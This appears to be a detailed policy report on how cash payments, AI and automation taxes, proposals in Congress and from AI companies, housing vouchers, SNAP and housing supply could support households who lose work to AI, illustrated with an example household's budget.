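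Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly all residents, including children. Jones and Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no fall in the share of people employed, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that the extra spending created local jobs, which offset any drop in willingness to work. A trial that pays a few scattered people would not show this effect.

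Alaska's dividend is a weak test of how cash payments affect rents because it is small and comes once a year. In 2019 it was $1,606, or $134 a month. A household might spend the payment on a car repair or a flight rather than look for a better flat. Alaska also had an oil boom when the payments began, which makes their effect on housing hard to isolate.

### What $1,000 a month for every adult would cost

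The United States has about 270 million adults. The yearly gross cost is:

270 million × $1,000 × 12 = $3.24 trillion

That is about 10% of the country's economic output and 62% of the roughly $5.2 trillion the federal government collected in fiscal year 2025. The net cost would be lower because many recipients would pay some or all of the money back in tax, but the government would still have to collect that tax.

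The table gives rough estimates of the revenue from several taxes. The estimates don't account for the ways people and companies would avoid the taxes, so most are probably too high for the rates shown.

| Source of money | Assumption | Yearly yield | Share of gross cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | $10,000 on each of about 400,000 | $4 billion | 0.1% |
| Sales of AI services | 3% of $200 billion | $6 billion | 0.2% |
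| Computing hardware | 10% of $500 billion | $50 billion | 1.5% |
| Land | 1% of $23 trillion | $230 billion | 7% |
| Half of leading AI companies' shares | 5% of $7 trillion | $350 billion | 11% |
| All company profits | double the current yield | $450 billion | 14% |
| All income from capital | 10 extra percentage points on $12 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 37% |

The sales and hardware totals are assumptions, chosen to be easy to scale. The land value is an estimate for 2009, and land is worth more now. The rows also overlap because company profits are part of income from capital, so adding them would count some money twice.

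Taxes on AI alone could not currently fund a universal payment of $1,000 a month. To raise the $3.24 trillion needed, a 3% tax on AI sales would require $108 trillion of sales, more than three times the size of the American economy. Taxing all capital would come much closer because it would cover the profits of every company that uses AI, as well as those that sell it.

If universal payments pushed up rents, some of the money would go to landowners, and a land tax would recover part of it. But the tax would also lower land prices, which would reduce the tax's revenue and leave existing homeowners poorer.

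Paying $1,000 a month only to the 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026 would cost about $83 billion a year, 2.6% of the cost of the universal version. Several of the taxes in the table could cover that. But the payments would miss people who had stopped looking for work, and officials would again have to decide who qualified.

Faster growth from AI would cover only a small part of the cost of a universal cash payment. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) models a case in which AI raises the economy's output by 16% after 30 years and everyone's income grows in proportion. Federal debt would end up below official projections by an amount equal to 39% of output, mostly because some spending, including benefits for people who have already retired, would grow more slowly than incomes. Beyond its normal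 growth with the economy, revenue would rise by only 0.14% of output, while a universal payment of $1,000 a month would cost about 10% of output.

Dynan and colleagues doubt that all of the improvement would last, because voters may not accept benefits and public services that grow more slowly than incomes. In their most disruptive case, 6% fewer people work and all the extra income goes to capital owners in the richest fifth. Many more people would then need support, and the money would have to come mainly from capital.

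### Whether to tax automation

Existing taxes give employers a reason to replace people. Suppose a worker would earn $40,000 and the employer would owe another 7.65% in payroll tax, for a total of $43,060. If software can do the job for $42,000, the employer saves $1,060, but the government loses $3,060 in the employer's payroll tax, plus the tax the worker would have paid. Without the payroll tax, hiring the person would have been cheaper. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made this argument when he called for taxes on robots and on AI tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, quotes him as saying that the current system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

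A tax on automation could correct that bias, and it would most discourage the so-so technologies that save employers little. It could also slow the change, giving workers more time to retrain or retire. And it would raise money as wages shrink. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour. Widespread displacement would therefore cut revenue just as more people needed help.

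Korinek and Lockwood nevertheless oppose taxing robots and computing hardware for now, because these are tools for producing other things and a tax on them would discourage the investment that makes the economy more productive. They compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. If a $100,000 robot would save a factory $105,000 over its life, a 10% tax would make it unprofitable, and the factory's customers would not get lower prices.

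Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax AI services when a consumer buys them. A person would pay tax on a chatbot subscription, but a manufacturer using the same model would not. Exempting businesses protects investment, but it does little to stop an insurer from replacing claims staff with AI, because the insurer pays no tax on the software. Unemployed people would also pay the tax when they buy taxed services. Korinek and Lockwood reply that governments can make consumption taxes progressive and use other spending to offset their effect on inequality. They also recommend taxing land and profits above what is needed to attract investment. Korinek has an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which would gain if governments avoided taxing computing. Anthropic had no say in the analysis, and the principle of not taxing business inputs is much older than AI.

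Whether to tax machines depends partly on the aim. A government that mainly wants revenue should probably avoid it, since a broad tax on consumption or profits raises more with less damage. A government that wants to slow displacement has to make replacing people more expensive and accept lower productivity. Taxable "robots" are also hard to define, because although industrial robots are easy to count, an AI system that drafts letters may be one feature of an office program.

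*Token Taxes*, a paper on the Oxford Martin School's website, proposes a surcharge each time someone pays to run a model, with audits to check the number of tokens. The tax would apply where people use AI instead of where the computers are, so countries without AI companies of their own could collect it. It would miss models that a company runs on its own machines, unless auditors could inspect those machines too.

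### Proposals in Congress

The best-known American proposal, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, combines a tax with a dividend. It would make AI companies with annual sales above $200 million give half of their shares to a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on dividends and on services such as housing, and that Sanders expects dividends of about $1,000 per person at first. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026).

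This would give the example household's two adults about $167 a month, about a fifth of the $800 gap they face while benefits last. At the same 5% rate, paying every adult $1,000 a month would require a fund of about $65 trillion.

The money may also be slow to arrive. The fund could not sell its shares, so the payments would have to come from the companies' dividends. Sanders acknowledged to Roll Call that many AI companies are not yet profitable. Their shares can be worth a lot because investors expect profits in ten years, but the fund could not use that value to help tenants pay this month's rent. If AI companies came to dominate the economy, however, the public's income from the shares would grow without Congress having to pass a new tax.

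Other bills would put the money into jobs and existing benefits. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would tax digital advertising, the use of AI, and "excess profits" at AI companies. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the bill would start a fund with $30 billion from the Treasury, repay that money from the taxes, and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. Kelly's office had not given a revenue estimate. Senator Wyden's draft bill uses the same 75% rate.

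Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs have proposed the most precise tax. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater, and the rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%. The money would create jobs in fields such as home building and child care, as Osmonbekov describes. Because the rates are linked to unemployment, they could change without a new vote. But they would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, and they would stay low if AI reduced hiring while people left the labour force.

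The Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), which Sanders commissioned, proposes a much longer list of measures. It calls for a robot tax on large corporations but gives no rate in its summary. It would also cut the working week to 32 hours with no loss of pay, require large companies to give workers at least 20% of their shares, and let workers elect at least 45% of the board. It would create a bank to help workers buy their employers, ban share buybacks, and provide at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Most of these ideas are older than generative AI and do not depend on the report's ChatGPT-based projection of job losses. A shorter week could spread the remaining work over more people, as seems to have happened with robots in Japan. But hourly pay would have to rise by 25% to match a 40-hour wage, which would give some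 employers a stronger reason to automate.

None of these bills had a realistic chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress. Their sponsors also have political reasons to make large promises. They published the bills before the November midterm elections, and Roll Call describes Kelly as a much-discussed candidate for president in 2028.

### Proposals from AI companies

| Proposer | Main proposals | How specific |
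|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capital accounts, longer unemployment benefits, and possibly a basic income | Unemployment levels for each stage, but few amounts and no tax rates |
| OpenAI | Public wealth fund and higher taxes on capital gains and AI earnings | Early ideas, open to revision |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | "Universal high income" | A prediction with no plan for funding |

Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that ties policies to the unemployment rate. If unemployment is around 5%, the framework would give Americans investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, and would support wage insurance and training. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help people who lose jobs soon, because investments take years to grow. If unemployment is around 10%, the framework would extend unemployment insurance and provide monthly payments to people whose benefits had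 run out and to new graduates who had searched for work without success.

Those payments would help two groups that existing insurance misses, and they would reach the example household when its shortfall is greatest. But unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so with a 10% threshold, both groups and the household could wait years for the payments. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages and labour force participation, but it doesn't say what changes in them would trigger the payments.

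Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests new taxes, and possibly a basic income or public ownership of shares, if unemployment rises higher than the country has known before, but says the company is less certain about these measures. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could fund a basic income, Roll Call reports. Anthropic has also said it is willing to help pay for the policies it recommends, and it committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme. That sum would pay about 29,000 people $1,000 a month for one year.

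In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Altman, who had long supported a basic income, now thinks fixed cash payments would not be enough. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Altman prefers giving people a stake in AI companies or a share of computing power. A share of computing power would help a displaced worker pay rent only if they could sell it.

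These companies would pay some of the taxes they suggest, which makes the proposals more credible. They would also benefit, because payments to displaced workers would reduce public pressure to slow AI down, and recipients could keep buying what AI produces. Zuckerman (2026) argues in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owned their shares would lose money by regulating them strictly.

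### Governments' interest in AI dividends

President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that AI companies could give "pieces" of themselves to the American public. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) notes that no legal mechanism for this existed. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the idea, warning that joint control of AI by the state and companies could lead to mass surveillance.

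Wallstreetcn reports that South Korea's presidential policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, suggested a "citizen dividend" funded by unusually large AI profits. South Korea has no leading AI developer, but its chipmakers have made enormous profits from AI that the country could tax.

German ministers have been more cautious. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said in November 2026 that the question of a basic income deserved serious consideration, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, suggested that one could cushion the disruption. Neither man gave an amount or a source of funding. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), published by a network that campaigns for basic income, presents their remarks as a significant shift. Germany's employment agency expects AI to remove about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and create a similar number. That forecast would be a reason to fund help for people changing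 jobs before paying everyone an income.

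## Housing aid, food aid and housing supply

Rent subsidies and food aid already exist, while most of the cash payments proposed for people displaced by AI are still only bills or company statements. In the United States, food aid usually arrives within a month and reaches most people who qualify. A rent subsidy can take years to arrive, and most eligible households never get one.

### Housing vouchers

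A housing voucher is a federal subsidy for renting in the private market. The tenant pays about 30% of household income, after some deductions, toward rent and utilities, and the local housing agency pays the rest, up to a limit set for the area. If the example household's only income were its $1,800 wage, it would pay $540 of its $1,600 in rent and utilities, and the agency would pay $1,060.

A voucher protects people best if they already have it when they lose a job. Under the 30% rule, the example household would pay $1,440 with both wages, $990 while unemployment benefits last and $540 after they end. For its payment to fall, the household would only have to report the lost wage.

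People who apply for rental aid after a layoff are in a much worse position, because Congress funds a limited number of subsidies. Only about one in four eligible households gets any federal rental assistance. A 2021 analysis of federal data by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank that favours more aid, found that families who received vouchers had waited nearly two and a half years on average. Recipients then have to find a landlord who will accept the voucher before it expires. *Using HUD Administrative Data to Estimate Success Rates and Search Durations for New Voucher Recipients* (Ellen, O'Regan and Strochak, 2021) found that only about 60% succeeded.

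Britain's main benefit for people on low incomes includes help with rent for everyone who qualifies. The first payment usually takes about five weeks to arrive, and a local cap often leaves part of the rent uncovered.

### Whether vouchers raise other tenants' rents

Vouchers let some poor tenants pay more, which could push up rents for those without them. *Rent Vouchers and the Price of Low-Income Housing* (Susin, 2002) compared the 90 largest American metropolitan areas and estimated that vouchers had raised the rents of low-income households by 16% on average. By that estimate, poor tenants without vouchers paid $8.2 billion more in rent, while voucher holders gained $5.8 billion.

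Eriksen and Ross (2015), in *Housing Vouchers and the Price of Rental Housing*, followed the same homes over time as the number of vouchers grew, and found no effect on rents overall. Rents did rise for homes priced near the voucher limit in cities where housing supply responds little to demand. Their method is more convincing than comparing areas with many vouchers to areas with few, because rents in areas with many vouchers may have been rising for other reasons. Comparing each home with its own past removes many of the differences between areas.

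A programme open to everyone who qualifies might affect rents more. The federal government tried this in the 1970s in and around Green Bay, Wisconsin, where few homes were vacant, and South Bend, Indiana, where many were. RAND researchers saw almost no change in market rents in either area. But *Are Housing Benefit an Effective Way to Redistribute Income?* (Fack, 2006) used a French reform to estimate that each extra euro of housing benefit raised the rent of new claimants by 78 cents. Neither American area contained a large, expensive city, where rents might respond more.

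### One-off payments to prevent homelessness

Emergency rental assistance pays a tenant's overdue rent and sometimes a few months of future rent. Congress provided about $46.5 billion for it through two laws passed in December 2020 and March 2021. Local governments had to build application systems from scratch, and by the end of June 2021 they had paid out only about $3 billion.

Smaller local programmes can act within days. *The Impact of Homelessness Prevention Programs on Homelessness* (Evans, Sullivan and Wallskog, 2016) studied a Chicago hotline whose funds ran out and returned unpredictably. Eligible people who called when money was available were 76% less likely to enter a shelter in the next six months than those who called when it was not. *Do Homelessness Prevention Programs Prevent Homelessness?* (Phillips and Sullivan, 2023) confirmed the finding with a randomised trial in Santa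 Clara County, California, where payments averaging about $2,000 reduced homelessness by 81% within six months.

Those percentages apply to a small risk, since most people in both studies would have avoided homelessness anyway. Evans and colleagues estimated the cost at $10,300 for each person kept out of a shelter. The Chicago programme also required callers to show that they could pay future rent, which suits someone starting a new job next month. For the example household, $2,000 would cover five weeks of rent and utilities, and then the shortfall would return.

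Pandemic rental aid had weaker results. *The Effects of Emergency Rental Assistance During the Pandemic* (Collinson, DeFusco and colleagues, 2024) used lotteries in four cities to compare applicants who received money with those who did not. The money modestly increased rent payments and improved mental health but had little effect on whether people kept their homes. The researchers suggest that other government support at the time had already protected many applicants.

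### Eviction bans and food

An eviction moratorium is a temporary ban on removing tenants. It takes effect at once and has no waiting list, but tenants still owe the rent. The federal ban ran from September 2020 until the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021. *The Rent Eats First* cites research that found landlords filed 1.55 million fewer eviction cases than usual in that period.

That study tested whether ending the ban left more renters short of food. It used 460,474 responses to a Census Bureau survey from July 2021 to May 2022, leaving out nine places that kept their own bans. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change among renters with the change among homeowners, whom the ban did not cover:

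Estimated effect = rise among renters − rise among owners = 1.71 − 0.65 = 1.06 percentage points

Food insufficiency among renters had been 13.1%, so this is an increase of about 8%. Among renters with children, the estimated increase was 3.17 percentage points, or 20%. The result held when the researchers matched renters to owners with similar incomes, ages and jobs. They also repeated the test a year later, when no ban ended, and on people's eyesight, which a ban should not affect. They found no effect in either case.

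Another policy change could still explain some of the increase. Federal pandemic unemployment benefits ended on 6 September 2021, ten days after the ban, in every state that had not already stopped them. The study adjusts for whether people were working but not for whether they had just lost benefits, and Ganong and Noel found that grocery spending drops sharply when benefits stop. If renters relied on these benefits more than owners did, the estimate is too high. For renters as a whole, the effect also became clear only after about four months, when monthly child tax credit payments were ending, though the study adjusts for those payments. Fewer than 8% of the people invited to take the survey responded.

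### Lawyers for tenants and pauses for owners

Few tenants in the eviction courts described earlier had a lawyer. New York City began offering free lawyers to low-income tenants in 2017, a few ZIP codes at a time, so researchers could compare areas with and without the program. Cassidy and Currie (2023), in *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, found that tenants with lawyers owed less after judgment and were less likely to face an eviction warrant. A lawyer can win a tenant more time or a repayment plan, but a tenant without a wage will struggle to make the payments.

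Mortgage forbearance lets homeowners pause or reduce their payments and make them up later. In March 2020 Congress made it available for up to a year to anyone with a federally backed mortgage who reported hardship, with no proof required. Roughly 70% of mortgages were federally backed. Cherry, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Government and Private Household Debt Relief during COVID-19*, found that about a third of borrowers in forbearance kept paying in full, apparently keeping the option to pause in case they needed it. In normal times, large lenders also often grant forbearance after a job loss. Renters have no equivalent right and depend on their landlord's willingness to wait for the rent.

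### How SNAP calculates a benefit

SNAP, the main American food programme, has to pay everyone who qualifies. States generally have 30 days to decide on an application, or seven for people with almost no money. USDA estimated that 88% of eligible people took part in 2022. Benefits come on a card that works only for groceries, and the formula is:

Monthly benefit = maximum for the household's size − 30% × net income

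USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Maximum Allotments* lists maximum monthly benefits of $546 for two people and $994 for four. The maximum for four rose to $1,023 in October 2026, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026). For SNAP, net income excludes a fifth of wages, a standard deduction ($209 for two people in 2026) and up to $744 of housing costs above half of the remaining income.

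If the example household is two adults without children, its monthly income of $3,300 while unemployment benefits last is above SNAP's usual limit of about $2,290. In states with higher limits, it would get at most a token payment. Once the unemployment benefits end, its net income is $487 a month and SNAP pays about $400.

| Per month, after unemployment benefits end | Rent and utilities paid | SNAP | Left after rent and food |
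|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | $1,600 | $0 | −$700 |
| SNAP | $1,600 | $400 | −$300 |
| Voucher | $540 | $0 | +$360 |
| SNAP and voucher | $540 | $180 | +$540 |

The household could pay for both rent and food with SNAP and a voucher, but not with SNAP alone. Even with both, it would fall far short of covering its $1,600 in other bills. The voucher lowers the SNAP payment because the household's housing costs no longer reduce its net income.

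SNAP does not require a work history, so it can help graduates who have never had a job. But people under 22 who live with their parents have to apply with them, and the parents' income often disqualifies the whole family.

### Work rules when jobs are scarce

Adults covered by SNAP's work rules can receive only three months of benefits in three years unless they work, train or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. For someone who receives unemployment insurance for six months, food aid could end nine months after the layoff if the three months begin when those payments stop. In the example household, the maximum benefit would then drop from $546 to $298 because only one adult would still qualify, and that adult's wage would count as before.

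A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 extended these rules to people aged 55 to 64 and to parents whose youngest child is 14 or older, as ABC News' *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (2026) explains. It also removed exemptions for homeless people, veterans and former foster youth.

In a weak labour market, the most important change is to the waivers that let states suspend the time limit in particular areas. Before the law, an area could qualify if unemployment was over 10% or if it had too few jobs for the people affected, according to FRAC's *HR 1 Changes to SNAP Time Limits*. Now, outside Alaska and Hawaii, only the 10% test remains. In 2025, 28 states had a waiver for at least some areas, all under the jobs test that Congress removed. Ballotpedia's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program work requirements* reports that USDA listed no states with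 waivers in February 2026.

A county would not qualify if unemployment doubled from 4% to 8%, or if employers stopped hiring graduates but laid nobody off. People can satisfy the rule by volunteering, so a lack of jobs doesn't automatically end their benefits, but they have to find a placement and document their hours.

*Employed in a SNAP?* (Gray, Leive and colleagues, 2023) used records from Virginia to study work rules for food aid, which applied only below a certain age. The rules cut participation among the adults they covered by 53%, with no clear effect on employment, although supporters argue that they push people towards jobs and independence. The study followed people under the older rules, in a growing economy, when finding work should have been easier than it would be after large job losses.

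### Why SNAP enrolment has fallen

USDA counted 36.1 million people on SNAP in July 2026, 5.5 million (13.3%) fewer than a year before, as reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. SNAP Participation Drops 5.5 Million From July 2025 to July 2026* (2026). CBPP's *SNAP Tracker* puts the decline at 5.7 million by August. USDA revised its figures for many earlier months in September 2026, so older articles give slightly different totals.

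The official counts do not record why people left SNAP. Rachel Sheffield of the conservative Heritage Foundation told ABC News that it would be a step forward if they were leaving because they had found work. CBPP counters in *With School Year Starting, Children's Participation in SNAP Continues Rapid Decline* (2026) that need had not declined, because unemployment was steady and real wages fell. Enrolment was already falling before the law. FRAC's *SNAP Participation Dashboard* shows a drop of more than 800,000 between January and July 2025, so the law cannot account for all of the decline since then.

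Work rules explain only part of the fall in SNAP enrolment. In the 29 states with data, children make up 42% of the people who have left the programme, and the time limit does not apply to children or to parents of children under 14. CBPP points to another part of the law, which will require most states to pay 5% to 15% of SNAP benefits from October 2027, depending on how often they pay the wrong amount. A state can lower its error rate by demanding more documents, but this also turns away eligible people who miss a deadline. In Arizona, where the agency struggled to keep up with the changes, enrolment fell by 49% from July 2025 to August 2026.

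By May 2026, enrolment had fallen to about the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast for 2030. The 88% participation rate from 2022 is therefore probably too high for workers who lose their jobs now.

### Demand at food banks

Food banks don't require formal proof of why people lost their wages, and many pantries hand out groceries the same day. In November 2026, the Tarrant Area Food Bank in North Texas prepared for 4,000 families at its annual Thanksgiving event and more than 5,400 came, according to CBS News' *Thanksgiving food bank demand surges across U.S. as grocery costs remain high* (2026). Feeding South Florida served 1.2 million people in 2024 and about 1.7 million in 2025, and expects to pass 2 million in 2026. Marketplace's *Food banks are getting more requests and fewer donations* (2026) reports that a large food bank in Philadelphia has received less from its donors,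 many of whom are short of money themselves.

Food banks cannot replace the benefits SNAP has stopped paying. The head of Feeding America, the national food bank network, says SNAP has historically provided nine meals for every one from a food bank (Johnson, 2026, *Food Banks Saw Demand Surge on Thanksgiving Amid Trump Administration SNAP Cuts*). If SNAP provides 13% fewer meals, food banks would have to replace about 1.2 meals for every one they now hand out, which would more than double the number they provide.

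None of this shows that AI is making people hungry. Food banks blame inflation, petrol prices and the SNAP cuts. *After losing federal food aid, more people turn to food pantries* (Haller, 2026) describes families in rural New York who lost benefits under the new work rules. The 5.5 million people who left SNAP in a year outnumber the 3.6 million possible job losses from AI calculated earlier, so AI could be affecting food banks without the effect being visible.

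Blake (2026), in *SNAP changes see millions of Texans go hungry*, reports that 6 million Texans are food insecure and that SNAP enrolment in the state fell by 20.8% in the year to September 2026. The food insecurity figure comes from 2024 data, so the fall in enrolment cannot have caused it.

### Food aid compared with cash

SNAP benefits free up money for rent, even though they cannot be spent on it. The example household spends $900 a month on food, so a $400 benefit could replace $400 of its own grocery money. In standard economic theory, the household should then behave as if it had received $400 in cash.

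*How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) used records from a grocery chain and found that each dollar of SNAP raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents, compared with no more than 10 cents for a dollar of cash. At that rate, a household receiving $400 in SNAP would spend $200 to $240 more on food and have $160 to $200 more for other bills. *Consumption Responses to In-Kind Transfers* (Hoynes and Schanzenbach, 2009) studied the programme's introduction in the 1960s and 1970s and found effects closer to those of cash.

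Food aid seems to do more per dollar than cash to make sure people eat. In the OpenResearch trial, payments of $1,000 a month reduced food insecurity only temporarily. But a tenant facing eviction may need rent money more than better meals, and cash lets them choose.

Giving out food can also lower its price. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) compared Mexican villages that received boxes of food with villages that received money. Food prices were about 4% lower in the villages that received food, which also helped neighbours who bought their own food but hurt local farmers and shops. SNAP would not have this effect, because it increases demand in shops without bringing in food.

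### Building more homes

New housing takes years to plan and build, so it cannot help a household whose savings last ten weeks, but it could lower the rent households pay during later layoffs. *Local Effects of Large New Apartment Buildings in Low-Income Areas* (Asquith, Mast and Reed, 2023) found that a new building reduced rents in nearby flats by about 6% compared with flats slightly further away or near sites that developers built on later.

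New flats are usually expensive, but they can help poorer tenants by starting a chain of moves. Someone leaves an older flat for a new one, a second person moves into the older flat and vacates another, and so on. Mast (2023) traced these chains in *The Effect of New Market-Rate Housing Construction on the Low-Income Housing Market* and estimated that a new building for 100 people eventually lets 45 to 70 people move out of neighbourhoods with below-median incomes, mostly within three years.

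Studies disagree about how new buildings affect rents for the cheapest homes nearby. *Build Baby Build?* (Damiano and Frenier, 2020) found that rents near new buildings in Minneapolis fell for expensive flats but rose by 6.6% for the cheapest third, perhaps because the new buildings made the area more attractive. Evidence from a whole city avoids comparing one street with the next. Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser building on most of its residential land in 2016. *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2023) estimated that six years later, rents for three-bedroom homes were more than 20% lower than they would have been without the change.

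A 6% rent cut would save the example household at most $96 a month, and a 20% cut would save $320, but the household would be $2,300 short once benefits end. Landlords also have to pay for repairs, insurance and property tax, so no amount of building will bring rents down to what people with no income can afford. They also need a subsidy. More homes would reduce the cost of that subsidy and give voucher holders a better chance of finding a flat.

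### Rent control

Rent control limits how much a landlord can raise the rent. In places such as San Francisco, it can protect tenants from steep rent increases while they are out of work, but it doesn't replace their wages. Diamond, McQuade and Qian (2019), in *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality*, studied a 1994 vote that extended San Francisco's controls to small buildings completed before 1980. Tenants in those buildings became 10% to 20% more likely to stay at their address. But landlords converted or redeveloped many of the homes, which cut the rental housing they offered by 15% and raised rents across the city by an estimated 5.1%.

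Supporters point out that newer laws try to avoid this loss of housing. Oregon and California passed statewide limits in 2019 that allow yearly increases of several percentage points above inflation and exempt buildings less than 15 years old. These looser limits should discourage construction less than strict ones do. They also protect tenants less, because someone paying $1,600 a month could legally face an increase of well over $100 a month in the same year as a layoff.
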